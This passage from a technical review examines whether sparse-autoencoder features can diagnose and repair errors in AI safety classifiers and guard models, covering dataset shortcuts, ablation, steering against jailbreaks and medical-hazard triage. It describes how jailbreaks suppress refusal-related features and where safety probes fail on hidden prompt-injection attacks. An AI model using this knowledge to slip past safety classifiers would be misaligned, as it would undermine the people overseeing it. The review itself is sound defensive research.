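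| | Weight, all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Feature 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.80 |

Feature 1 has the larger weight, but it loses 85% of that weight without dataset C. Because retention is the minimum across datasets, one such dataset is enough to give a feature low retention.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights are shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), as are 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). But the share on Llama is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. It also rises with the number of features included, from 25% of the top 20 to 43% of the top 200. The 28% figure therefore shouldn't be treated as a measured property of the probe, although even the strictest cut-off leaves seven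 heavily weighted features that depend mostly on one dataset.

Of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, eight are *pure dataset shortcuts*, which are active less than 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. They barely separate the two labels and mainly identify a source, as a feature for email formatting might. The other six are *context-dependent shortcuts*. They are active at least 1.5 times as often on harmful prompts, so they look like good evidence of harm, but their weight still depends on one dataset. One kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was missing. An engineer who looked only for features that fail to separate harmful from harmless prompts would miss these six. This division is even less stable than the total. If the boundary is a ratio of 1.0, 11 of the 14 are context-dependent, and if it is 2.0, only one is.

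Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to harm. For example, a feature might respond to attempts to extract a secret. Nearly all the password attacks in this collection are in Mosscap, so a probe trained without Mosscap would probably give that feature little weight. Its retention would be low even though it detects a real attack. This may be true of some of the six shortcuts, out of 14, that depend on Mosscap. Fomin doesn't list what the 14 features respond to, so we can't tell how many are formatting quirks and how many are signs of an attack that only one dataset covers.

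Fomin checked retention against other measures of a feature's quality. Features above the cut-off gave more information about the label than those below it (0.048 against 0.020 on average), and were active at more similar rates across the harmful datasets. A feature for a formatting quirk would score poorly on both measures, but so would a feature for a rare type of attack.

### How much a probe can tell about a prompt's source

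Fomin also trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the SAE features and 86.4% using the raw activations of the same layer, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets. Information about the source is therefore available throughout the activations, not only in a few odd features.

The harm probe uses some of the directions that identify a prompt's source dataset, but most of its weight vector lies outside them. By Fomin's measure, 9.2% of the weight vector lies within the 16 directions that best identify the dataset, compared with 0.4% expected for 16 random directions.

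### Switching the shortcuts off

Ablating the 14 shortcuts on Llama lowered the average AUC over the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Some individual datasets changed more, with AUC rising by 0.028 on deepset, a small dataset, and falling by 0.024 on jayavibhav. Fomin doesn't report how many individual verdicts the ablation corrected or made wrong.

The results on Gemma were slightly better. Zeroing its 22 shortcuts raised accuracy on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. The other six attempted fixes, all tested on Llama, did no better.

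| Attempted fix | Change in accuracy on left-out datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Zero the 22 shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a classifier that names the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance harmful and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Give every dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Project out the 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |

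Training against a dataset classifier means training a network to produce internal vectors that help detect harm but don't help a second network predict which dataset a prompt came from. This raised accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered it on Mosscap by 9, and Fomin found no settings that both improved average accuracy and were stable between training runs.

Five of the seven fixes are forms of retraining on the same data. None of those five beat zeroing the shortcuts, so the study gives no evidence that retraining without new examples would have worked better. But the comparison is only rough, because the zeroing was done on a different chat model.

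Fomin offers two explanations for the failures. One is redundancy, meaning other features carry the same information as the shortcuts. Suppose four features respond to Mosscap's password message, and each adds 2 to the log-odds score of a harmless prompt that is 3 above the threshold. Zeroing one feature leaves the score 1 above the threshold, so the prompt is still flagged. The other explanation is that the directions that identify a dataset overlap with those that help detect harm, so removing a shared direction removes useful evidence along with the shortcut.

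The comparison with random projections described earlier directly supports the overlap, but the evidence for redundancy is weaker. Fomin ablated only the shortcuts among the top 50 features, while 86 of the top 200 (43%) fell below the same cut-off, so most of the known shortcuts were still active. The successful SHIFT repair, by contrast, switched off most of the features that people examined.

The 14 shortcuts may also have had little influence before they were ablated. A shortcut made an average difference of 0.32 between the scores of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 1.08 for the other features. Fomin doesn't report ablating 14 stable features for comparison or say whether the probe was refitted after the ablation. Refitting would have let the remaining features compensate for the missing shortcuts. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between the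 two kinds of test.

Part of the gap may come from the threshold. The threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across individual datasets. Using 0.01 for all of them instead of the default 0.5 raised the overall F1 from 0.793 to 0.848. This overstates what an operator could achieve, because Fomin chose 0.01 using the same predictions that produced these scores. F1 also isn't comparable with accuracy. Still, the improvement suggests that some errors on new datasets are calibration errors, which can be fixed without repairing features.

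### Explanations weighted by retention

Fomin also uses retention to change how the probe's verdicts are explained. The adjustment multiplies each feature's contribution, of the kind listed earlier for the ARIA jailbreak, by its retention:

adjusted contribution of feature j = z_j w_j r_j

If features 1 and 2 from the invented example have activities of 1.5 and 1.0, their ordinary contributions are 3.0 and 1.5. Their adjusted contributions are 0.45 and 1.2, so feature 2 ranks first after the adjustment.

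The adjustment changed the list of the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. Features that dropped off the list had an average retention of 0.265, and those that replaced them averaged 0.990. The adjustment therefore has a large effect, but these figures don't show that it improves the explanations, because multiplying by retention is bound to push features with low retention down the list. Nobody has tested whether people find the new lists more accurate or more useful, and Fomin leaves that to future work.

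The adjusted list can hide the cause of an error, because the probe still computes its score from z_j w_j. If a shortcut caused a false positive, it should be at the top of the list, but the adjustment moves it down. An engineer debugging the probe would do better to compare the two lists and start with the features that rank high on the ordinary list and low on the adjusted one.

### Does the SAE lose the evidence of harm?

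Tracing errors to features is most direct when the probe takes SAE features as its input, but this can make the probe less accurate. On Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin's SAE probe had an AUC of 0.838 on left-out datasets, compared with 0.912 for the probe on raw activations. Much of the difference in accuracy comes from BIPIA, a dataset whose attacks are hidden in emails, code and tables. At layer 27, the raw probe was right on 59.9% of BIPIA's prompts and the SAE probe on 26.1%. BIPIA is about a seventh of the collection, so it accounts for 4.8 points of the 7.8-point difference in overall accuracy. The SAE probe was as good or better on several other datasets, and it was better overall on Gemma-3-27B.

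*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) found a more consistent disadvantage for SAE features, with probes on raw activations doing better on all four models tested. The gap was widest on Llama-3.1-8B, where the AUC was 0.867 for raw activations and 0.477 for SAE features, slightly worse than chance. It was narrowest on the larger Llama-3.3-70B, with AUCs of 1.000 and 0.949. Rahman didn't test Gemma-3-27B, so these results don't contradict Fomin's exception.

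Rahman's explanation is that an SAE learns to reconstruct the directions in which activations vary most, while some of the evidence of harm lies in directions in which they vary little, so it would end up in the error term e. A 2025 research update from Google DeepMind gives some support for this. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained one probe on the activations of the chat model Gemma 2 9B and another on an SAE's reconstruction of them, which leaves out e. The second probe scored only 0.002 lower than the first on new prompts from the training sources, but 0.048 lower on prompts from other sources. In this case, leaving out e mattered more on unfamiliar data, where a safety classifier most needs to work.

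Rahman therefore proposes using raw activations to detect jailbreaks and SAE features to explain the prompts that the probe flags. The explanation lists the prompt's most active features, and for 98% of harmful prompts the top ten included a concept related to safety. Rahman's summary gives no corresponding figure for harmless prompts, so it is hard to know how informative the list is. The list also describes the prompt without showing why the raw probe flagged it. To show that, an engineer would have to multiply each feature's activity by its effective weight, w·d_j, and calculate how much of the score comes from e.

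### Faults in the training data

A shortcut can come from the data, the classifier, or both. The data is at fault if an irrelevant property predicts the label in the training prompts, because any competent classifier may learn to use that property. A simple check is to train a different kind of classifier on the same prompts and see whether it makes the same errors.

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes on synthetic prompts to detect requests related to bioweapons. They describe the work as preliminary. When they read the texts that activated the most important features, they found one for academic formatting, such as instructions about word counts and italics. It had a large negative weight, so formatting instructions made the probe more likely to classify a prompt as harmless.

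The probe had learned this correctly from its data. In three of the synthetic datasets, the feature was active on 10% to 15% of prompts, and most of those were harmless. When Bricken and colleagues removed the feature and refitted the probe, performance fell on those three datasets and stayed about the same on a set of human prompts. As in the *FIND* experiments, the fall isn't a reason to reject the repair, but the human prompts showed no gain to justify it.

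They then added similar formatting requests to harmful prompts, and both the feature-based probe and an ordinary probe on raw activations rated almost all of them harmless. The raw probe's failure is more useful for diagnosis because that probe had no separate weight for academic formatting, yet it had learned the same shortcut, so the common cause was the training data. Adding harmful prompts with academic formatting to that data would address the cause for both probes, while deleting one SAE feature could repair only the probe that used it.

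Smith and colleagues used SAE features to correct a dataset before training the final probe. They compared harmful requests from HarmBench, which tests whether chat models refuse, with ordinary requests from Alpaca, a collection of instructions and questions. One of the best features for telling the two apart seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and standardised the formatting.

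After this cleaning, an ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on prompts from other sources, including jailbreaks that weren't in its training data and harmful-looking prompts with a harmless purpose, such as putting the text in capital letters. Probes that used only a few SAE features did well on the training sources but less well on other sources. The SAE was thus more useful for inspecting the data than for classifying prompts. Smith and colleagues note that the cleaning probably helped the linear probe too, so their comparison may make it look better than it is. They didn't measure the linear probe's performance on the uncleaned data.

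Smith and colleagues also doubt that an SAE was essential. Another team had found similar faults by reading the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary linear probe. Smith and colleagues think reading those texts would have worked for them too, given more time, but they aren't sure they would have noticed the question marks without the SAE.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found the same kind of shortcut without using SAE features. They trained probes on pairs of datasets, one harmful and one harmless. They then used GPT-4o to replace only the dangerous content in the harmful prompts, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o also paraphrased the rewrites to change their phrasing and structure, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless across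 the six combinations of model and dataset tested.

This is stronger evidence than a list of features because changing the suspected cause also changed the probes' classifications. The probes reacted largely to how harmful datasets phrase their requests. They also reacted to individual words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest.

Wang and colleagues compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words and short phrases. Naive Bayes correctly classified at least 84% of new prompts from the training sources, and over 95% for most pairs of datasets. The datasets are therefore easy to separate by wording alone, but this doesn't show that a probe has to separate them that way. Wang and colleagues go too far when they suggest that probing itself detects only superficial patterns, since a similar probe used by Smith and colleagues transferred almost perfectly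 after they cleaned the data.

Training on a wider range of data may also help. Wang and colleagues' probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 7.5% or 29% of HarmBench's harmful requests, depending on which harmful dataset they trained it on. Fomin's probe on the same chat model, trained on all the datasets except HarmBench, caught 42.8%, which is still poor. The two probes differ in other ways, so the variety of the data may not explain the whole difference.

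### Faults in the classifier

Classifiers trained on the same prompts can make different errors, and the data alone can't explain these differences. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of an AI agent's tools. When Fomin left it out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe on the raw activations of layer 50 caught 28.7%, while one on the same layer's SAE features caught all of them. These figures use a fixed threshold of 0.5, so a poorly placed threshold could explain some of the misses. Even so, the chat model and the probe's input affected what the probe learned from the same examples.

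A guard that generates its verdict as text may also represent the harm internally but fail to use that information in the verdict. *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen et al., 2026) presents results consistent with this. The paper used an SAE to find features in Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard that reads a whole text before judging it, that were more active on unsafe texts than on safe ones. It scored each feature by the difference in its average activity between the two groups, divided by the spread of its activity. It then typically kept the 32 highest-scoring features and added up their activities to produce a risk score at every token. The aim was to stop a chat model's harmful reply while it was still being written, rather than to repair the guard.

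The risk score often detected harm better than the guard's own verdicts. Average F1 rose from 84.4 to 90.8 on three sets of prompts and from 77.7 to 84.3 on three sets of replies. The improvement on replies came entirely from SafeRLHF, where F1 rose from 63.2 to 88.8. On the other two sets, F1 fell by 2 to 4 points.

Fang and colleagues conclude that the guard detects more risk internally than its verdicts show. If so, some of its false negatives come from its final steps rather than a missing feature, which would make them good candidates for a feature repair. But F1 depends on the threshold, and the new score has its own, so changing the guard's original threshold might have produced some of the same improvement. Their method of choosing the 32 features is also risky. It ranks features by how much their activity differs between safe and unsafe samples, which is how Smith and colleagues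 found the question-mark feature, and the ranking alone can't distinguish a feature like that from one that detects harm.

In *Training Sparse Autoencoders on Prompt-Guard*, a course project at ETH Zurich, Finke and Zollikofer (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of a much smaller, dedicated classifier, Meta's first Prompt Guard (Prompt-Guard-86M). They published the weights and code, and state that the same method works on any classifier compatible with the Hugging Face software library. This version of Prompt Guard is an obvious candidate for debugging because it raises many false alarms. Its activations are also used only to produce its own verdict, so an engineer could change one of its features without the risk of altering a chat model's replies, as there would be with a probe.

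## Do feature interventions correct safety errors in practice?

A limited literature search, centred on Llama Guard, found no study that corrected a named guard's errors by changing its internal features. The search terms did not include ShieldGemma, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard or Prompt Guard, so such a study may exist. The closest work on a named guard is by Fang and colleagues, who built a risk score from Qwen3Guard's features. Their score replaces the guard's verdicts instead of repairing them. *ASGuard* (2025), despite its name, is about changing chat models.

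The best evidence comes from language models used for tasks other than safety classification. Feature interventions corrected few errors in medical triage. They made chat models more resistant to jailbreaks but somewhat less useful.

### Missed hazards in medical messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two language models 400 short patient messages and notes. Physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide. Each model wrote a free-text reply, and a program counted the hazard as detected if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day". Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B detected 51 (35%).

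A linear probe on Qwen's layer 23 activations did much better, separating hazards from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues concluded that Qwen's activations contained information about the hazards that the model wasn't using in its replies, and tried to correct the missed hazards by intervening inside both models.

Steerling-8B passes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts, so an engineer can overwrite a concept's activity directly. The researchers overwrote the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. On Qwen, they trained an SAE at layer 14 and clamped 20 hazard-related features to their average activity on the hazards Qwen had caught. They also added a steering vector at the last token of the prompt. This vector is the average activation on caught hazards minus the average on missed ones, scaled to length 1. They used the same formula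 at layers 22 and 23 and counted these as two methods.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: set hazard concepts to a high natural value | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: clamp hazard features of the SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
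| Qwen: clamp random features of the SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: random vector, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |
| Qwen: steering vector, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The Steerling counts cover only the 200 messages that a physician wrote for the study. Suppressing hazard concepts broke more detections than it corrected, and the result was indistinguishable from suppressing random concepts (p = 0.84). Suppression was still the best of the five strengths tested, which is odd because strengthening a hazard concept should help a model detect hazards. The concepts may have been the wrong ones to change, since their average activity was nearly the same on caught hazards (0.053) as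 on missed ones (0.051).

Much of the change in Steerling's verdicts could be chance variation between replies. It detected 47 of these 132 hazards, or 36%. If every reply had an independent 36% chance of detecting the hazard, rerunning the unmodified model would correct about 30 misses and break about 30 detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and broke 29. Basu and colleagues generated the original replies by random sampling but don't report how often the verdicts change under a different random seed. Testing a guard that writes its verdict requires either measuring that rate or using settings that always produce the same reply.

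### Why the SAE changed nothing

Clamping SAE features changed none of Qwen's 144 verdicts on hazards, even at twice the features' natural values. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But a coding fault that stopped the edit from taking effect would also leave every verdict unchanged, and they report no positive control, such as an edit large enough to be expected to change some replies. The result is more surprising because their method also replaced Qwen's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which can change a model's behavior by itself.

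Their SAE was also unlikely to contain good features. They trained it on 62,662 token activations from the same 400 messages, which is fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, about 9% of the total, compared with fewer than 300 in Templeton and colleagues' much larger SAEs. With so many active, a single feature is unlikely to represent one recognisable property.

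The way they selected features creates another problem. They selected 3,695 features, nearly a quarter of the dictionary, whose activity differed between hazards and harmless messages. But missed hazards are hazards too, so these features may already have been active on them. Clamping the features to their average activity on caught hazards would then change very little. Comparing caught hazards with missed ones, as they did for the steering vector, would have been more useful.

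### What the steering vector achieved

At strength 10, the steering vector corrected 19 misses but caused 4 new ones, raising the number of detected hazards from 65 to 80. A split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, but strength 10 gave the best result of the several strengths tested. The researchers ran out of allotted computing time before testing a random vector at strength 10. At strength 5, a random vector caused more misses than it corrected.

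The vector could have produced this improvement by making Qwen recommend urgent care more often, whether or not a message described a hazard. Qwen originally raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless messages, and Basu and colleagues don't report the number after steering. Without that number, readers can't tell whether steering made Qwen better at distinguishing hazards or had the same effect as lowering a threshold. They also tested the vector on the same 144 hazards they used to calculate it, so the result might be weaker on new messages.

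At strength 1, the corrected and broken counts were equal for the steering vector at both layers and for the random vector. This may be partly because the researchers used random sampling for Qwen's original replies but always chose the most likely token in the steering-vector runs. The totals of 79 missed and 65 caught hazards match the sampled run, so the switch may have changed some verdicts.

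One way to break fewer correct verdicts is to steer only when the model is about to make a mistake. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends this for models that write programs, because constant steering corrupted 14.66% of correct code. For a safety classifier, though, predicting mistakes mostly makes steering unnecessary. There are only two possible verdicts, so an engineer who can reliably predict an error can correct it by reversing the verdict.

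### How large was the gap to begin with?

Basu and colleagues put the gap between Qwen's internal information and its replies at 53 percentage points. They subtract Qwen's detection rate of 45% from the probe's AUC of 98%, but those are different quantities. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy, which was 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 messages. Even if all 15 errors were missed hazards, the probe would have caught 129 of 144 hazards, or 90%, about twice Qwen's rate.

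Much of the remaining gap comes from how the replies were scored. The original program missed advice in the third person, such as a recommendation to contact the patient's healthcare provider. When the researchers refined it, Qwen's detection rate rose to 73%, leaving 39 misses instead of 79, so about half of the errors they tried to correct were probably not errors. They argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, because they scored the original and steered replies in the same way. But steering could still have "corrected" a reply just by changing "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor".

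Some of the other misses may not be errors either. The hazards include 37 cases about privacy or taking prescriptions as directed, where a sensible reply might contain no urgent phrase.

The probe's task may also have been easier than it seems, because the hazards and the harmless messages mostly came from different sources. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless messages came from real patients. A classifier that flagged every physician-written message and passed every real one would have an AUC of about 0.83 without detecting any danger. The probe's AUC was already 0.96 at the earliest layer, where Qwen has done little processing, so word choice alone probably carries much of the signal. Basu and colleagues don't report the probe's AUC separately for the two sources, so, as with Fomin's datasets, it's unclear how much of the high score in ordinary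 cross-validation comes from detecting harm rather than the source of the message.

These problems limit what the triage study can show about safety classifiers. It tested two models on one task, which was writing advice rather than labeling text. Its counts are good evidence that a probe's success doesn't guarantee a successful repair, but weak evidence that SAE repairs fail in general.

### Steering against jailbreaks

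SAE steering had a clear effect on the same Qwen model in a study of jailbreaks. In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) tested a method called CC-Delta on four chat models and thirteen kinds of attack. They used public, general-purpose SAEs trained by other researchers, including one with about 131,000 features for Qwen 2.5 7B. Basu and colleagues had trained their own SAE for this model because they believed no public one existed.

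CC-Delta selects features by comparing a harmful request on its own with the same request, word for word, inside a jailbreak:

1. For each feature, average its activity over the tokens of the request in both versions, ignoring the rest of the jailbreak. The change is Δ_j = average z_j (request alone) − average z_j (same words in the jailbreak).
2. Discard any feature that changes in more than 95% of the pairs, since a change that common probably reflects formatting.
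3. Keep only features that shift consistently in one direction, using a statistical test that allows for the tens of thousands of features examined.
4. Rank those features by |median Δ_j| divided by the standard deviation of Δ_j, and take the top n.

The ranking favours consistent changes over occasional large ones. A feature that changes by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 on three pairs scores 10, while one that changes by 0, 1 and 8 has the same median but scores about 0.2.

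When the chat model runs, CC-Delta adds each selected feature's average change back to the activations:

h' = h + α Σ (average Δ_j) d_j

The sum over the selected features is the same for every input, so an engineer can calculate it once as a single vector and run the chat model without the SAE. Steering through the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long per token as adding the vector.

That simplicity also limits CC-Delta's usefulness for a safety classifier. Like any fixed steering vector, it would move a linear probe's threshold without changing how the probe ranks prompts, although it could change the ranking produced by a guard model such as Llama Guard.

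Assogba and colleagues chose features and estimated their changes using 2,020 pairs from five kinds of attack, then tested the result on those five and eight others. Their safety score is 100 when the model gives no harmful help and lower when it complies. They also measured the model's usefulness by its general knowledge, instruction following, and fluency. The table gives the best safety scores on the twelve non-adaptive attacks. For the two steering methods, no measure of usefulness could fall by more than 10 points.

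| Chat model | No defence | SAE steering | Steering raw activations | Safety reminder in prompt | Separate filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

SAE steering improved safety on all four models. It also did better than Contrastive Activation Addition, which adds the average difference in raw activations at the same layer, although the two were nearly equal on Gemma-2-9B. But on Llama, a short reminder to behave responsibly did better than either method and had almost no effect on usefulness.

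The separate filter was OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that screened prompts before they reached the chat model. Using it produced the highest safety score in every row. The researchers assumed that it left usefulness unchanged because it doesn't alter the chat model, but they didn't measure how often it blocked harmless prompts. If it rarely did, an operator who could accept only a small loss of usefulness would have gained more from the filter.

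The same was true against an adaptive attack, which keeps revising its prompt in response to the chat model's replies. With losses limited to 10 points, SAE steering raised safety scores from 17–22 to 25–36, and the filter raised them to 36–39. When the researchers allowed losses of up to 25 points, SAE steering reached 63–68 on three of the models but only 34 on Gemma-2-9B. They correctly conclude that SAE steering can reach higher safety than the filter, but this applies only to operators who will accept those losses.

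The main side effect was worse instruction following, with scores falling by 7 to 9 points in the settings shown in the table. General knowledge scores fell by less than 3 points. At the strongest settings, safety scores were about 99 on every model, but fluency fell from almost 100 to 20 or below. A model that writes gibberish gives no harmful help, so an intervention that makes the model unusable can look successful if only safety is measured.

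The results were more encouraging on a separate set of 16,072 harmless prompts that look risky. As the researchers increased the intervention's strength, the models' willingness to answer those prompts fell more slowly than their fluency or ability to follow instructions.

### Effective features that nobody can interpret

Successful steering often needed tens to hundreds of features, which Assogba and colleagues suggest is why earlier attempts with a handful of features did poorly. Needing so many features also makes CC-Delta very different from a repair in which an engineer turns down one feature and knows what it represents.

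The researchers inspected the 25 highest-ranked features on Llama-3.1-8B. The first responded to text about freedom of speech and assembly, which could plausibly matter for refusals. The second had no recognisable pattern, and another seemed to be about healthy drinks. They conclude that it is hard to explain the model's behaviour by interpreting these features one at a time.

All 25 features were less active when the request was inside a jailbreak, and 19 were never active there in the training pairs. This fits Swain and Dutta's account, in which jailbreaks suppress features that refusal depends on. But most of the features listed have nearly the same average activity on plain requests, about 10.8 to 11.1, although their descriptions have nothing in common. They may instead respond to the position of the request, which comes near the start of a plain prompt and usually later in a jailbreak.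 Assogba and colleagues didn't test for an effect of position, but moving the same request to different positions in harmless text would be a simple check.

Removing either the word matching or the statistical test worsened the trade-off between safety and usefulness on Llama, so both contributed to the result even though the features they select are hard to interpret. An engineer could therefore use CC-Delta to improve a chat model's behaviour without being able to explain what was wrong with the model.

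### When the SAE reconstructs its input badly

An experiment with images gives clearer evidence that a poor SAE can turn a helpful intervention into a harmful one. Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, steered CLIP, a model that can classify a photograph by finding the class name that fits it best. For each image, they amplified all the active SAE features and added the resulting change to CLIP's activations. With the notation used for SAEs earlier, this gives

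h' = h + α(h − b_dec − e)

followed by rescaling to the original length. The constant b_dec is close to the average activation, so the method exaggerates whatever makes an image unusual. The error e enters the formula too, and a large error can push the activations in an irrelevant direction.

Steering improved accuracy on all nine datasets when the SAE was trained on unlabelled images from the same dataset. The researchers then trained one SAE on three datasets together and measured how much of the variation in CLIP's activations it failed to explain. On CIFAR-100, which contains images of everyday objects, the SAE left 21% unexplained, and steering raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. On CUB-200, which contains bird photographs, the SAE's error was 193% of the variation, worse than always guessing the average activation, and steering lowered accuracy by 3 percentage points.

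Steering reduced accuracy more on some datasets that the shared SAE was not trained on. Accuracy on aircraft images fell from 24.9% to 18.6%. Chatzoudis and colleagues added a rule that skips steering when an image's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set without labels. At one setting, the rule allowed steering on only 0.09% of the aircraft images and restored the original accuracy.

The rule mostly prevents losses instead of producing gains. On food photographs, steering every image raised accuracy slightly, from 80.7% to 81.1%, but the rule blocked nearly all of the steering. On satellite images, the rule allowed steering on more than half of the images at every setting, but accuracy never improved meaningfully. Reconstruction error is therefore a useful warning sign but doesn't reliably predict whether steering will help.

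Assogba and colleagues found even less of a connection when they compared 13 SAEs at the same layer of a Gemma model. Neither reconstruction error nor the number of active features consistently predicted the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The two findings are compatible because the methods use the SAE differently. CC-Delta adds a fixed vector, so the SAE's error matters only while the engineer is choosing features, not when the model receives a new prompt. Chatzoudis and colleagues use the SAE to calculate a new vector for every image, so the error on each image affects its correction.

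Accurate reconstruction also doesn't show which features matter for the task. When Chatzoudis and colleagues used the true labels of similar images to decide which features to amplify, accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by about 21 points instead of 3.5. But steering CLIP's raw activations with the same labels worked almost exactly as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from the labels, and a repair without retraining is supposed to need few labels.

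### Why repairs fail

The most common explanation for a failed ablation is redundancy. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) suspect it in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, where ablating three features failed to restore refusal in any of their four cases. Fomin also gives redundancy as one explanation for why removing shortcuts barely changed a probe.

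If removing features leaves a guard's verdict unchanged, those features may be redundant or irrelevant. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) explains how adding a feature can help distinguish these cases. Suppose features A and B both influence a guard. An engineer can remove A from a prompt the guard flags, and can also copy A's value from that prompt into a similar one the guard passes.

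| How the guard uses A and B | A removed from flagged prompt | A copied into passed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Still flagged | Now flagged |
| Both are necessary | Now passed | Still passed |
| A is irrelevant | Still flagged | Still passed |

Swain and Dutta's results resemble the second row, because removing one feature could stop a refusal but restoring it rarely brought the refusal back. If the results resemble the first row, the engineer needs to find the other features. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) describes a way to search for them. The method sets neurons linked to refusal to their average activity on safe queries, compares the effect with that of changing 300 control neurons, and then repeats the search to expose backups that take over.

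A repair can also fail because the model has the relevant information but doesn't use it in its output, which is Basu and colleagues' main explanation for the triage results. Strengthening the information won't help if no later layer responds to it. This problem applies mainly to guards that generate their verdicts as text, since a probe calculates its score directly from the activations. Basu and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that sends doubtful cases to a human. That may catch the errors, but it adds a second classifier and doesn't fix the first.

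*ASGuard* gives a related reason why ablation can fail. It identified attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed to a particular kind of jailbreak, but found that removing them wasn't enough. The paper attributes this to the removal disrupting a later refusal mechanism without changing the earlier judgement that led to the harmful reply. Its final method instead trains a scaling factor for the heads and then fine-tunes the model.

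Basu and colleagues propose that later layers compensated for their SAE edit, but this is harder to accept as a general explanation. Assogba and colleagues also edited a single layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, layer 19 rather than the layer 14 that Basu and colleagues edited, and changed the model's behaviour substantially. Later layers may compensate for some edits, but to show that this happened in their experiment, Basu and colleagues would need to measure the activations after layer 14. Compensation is plausible if the difference made by the edit shrinks from layer to layer, but if there is no difference immediately after the edit, the problem is the edit itself.

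The last common cause is choosing a feature because it correlates with the error. Steering can hide this mistake, since a strong enough push along almost any direction that affects the output will change some verdicts. In a small Gemma model, Che and Li studied a feature that is active on names the model doesn't recognise. Pushing the feature far beyond its natural range made the model decline to answer questions, but setting it to values that occur on real prompts had little effect.

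They measure this as the share of the natural difference in behaviour that a feature reproduces when set to its natural value. Suppose a guard flags 80% of one group of prompts and 10% of a matched group. If copying a feature's values from the first group into the second raises the flagged share to 17%, the feature reproduces 7 of the 70 percentage points, or 10%. Multiplying the feature's activity by twenty might still raise the flagged share to 80%. But most of the original difference came from something else, so amplifying the feature would add a new influence on the guard's decisions rather than correct the old one.

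## When is a feature repair better than retraining?

A feature repair is most useful when retraining takes a lot of time or compute, a suitable SAE already exists, and examples of the error are scarce. Linear probes rarely meet the first condition, because they can be refit in seconds. Large fine-tuned guards are more likely to meet it, but there is the least evidence that feature repairs work on classifiers of that kind.

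### What retraining costs

In *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of eight small language models and text encoders. Each probe used only 500 labelled prompts from one domain, such as finance or law, plus 100 more to choose the layer. The researchers report that the whole process takes seconds instead of hours.

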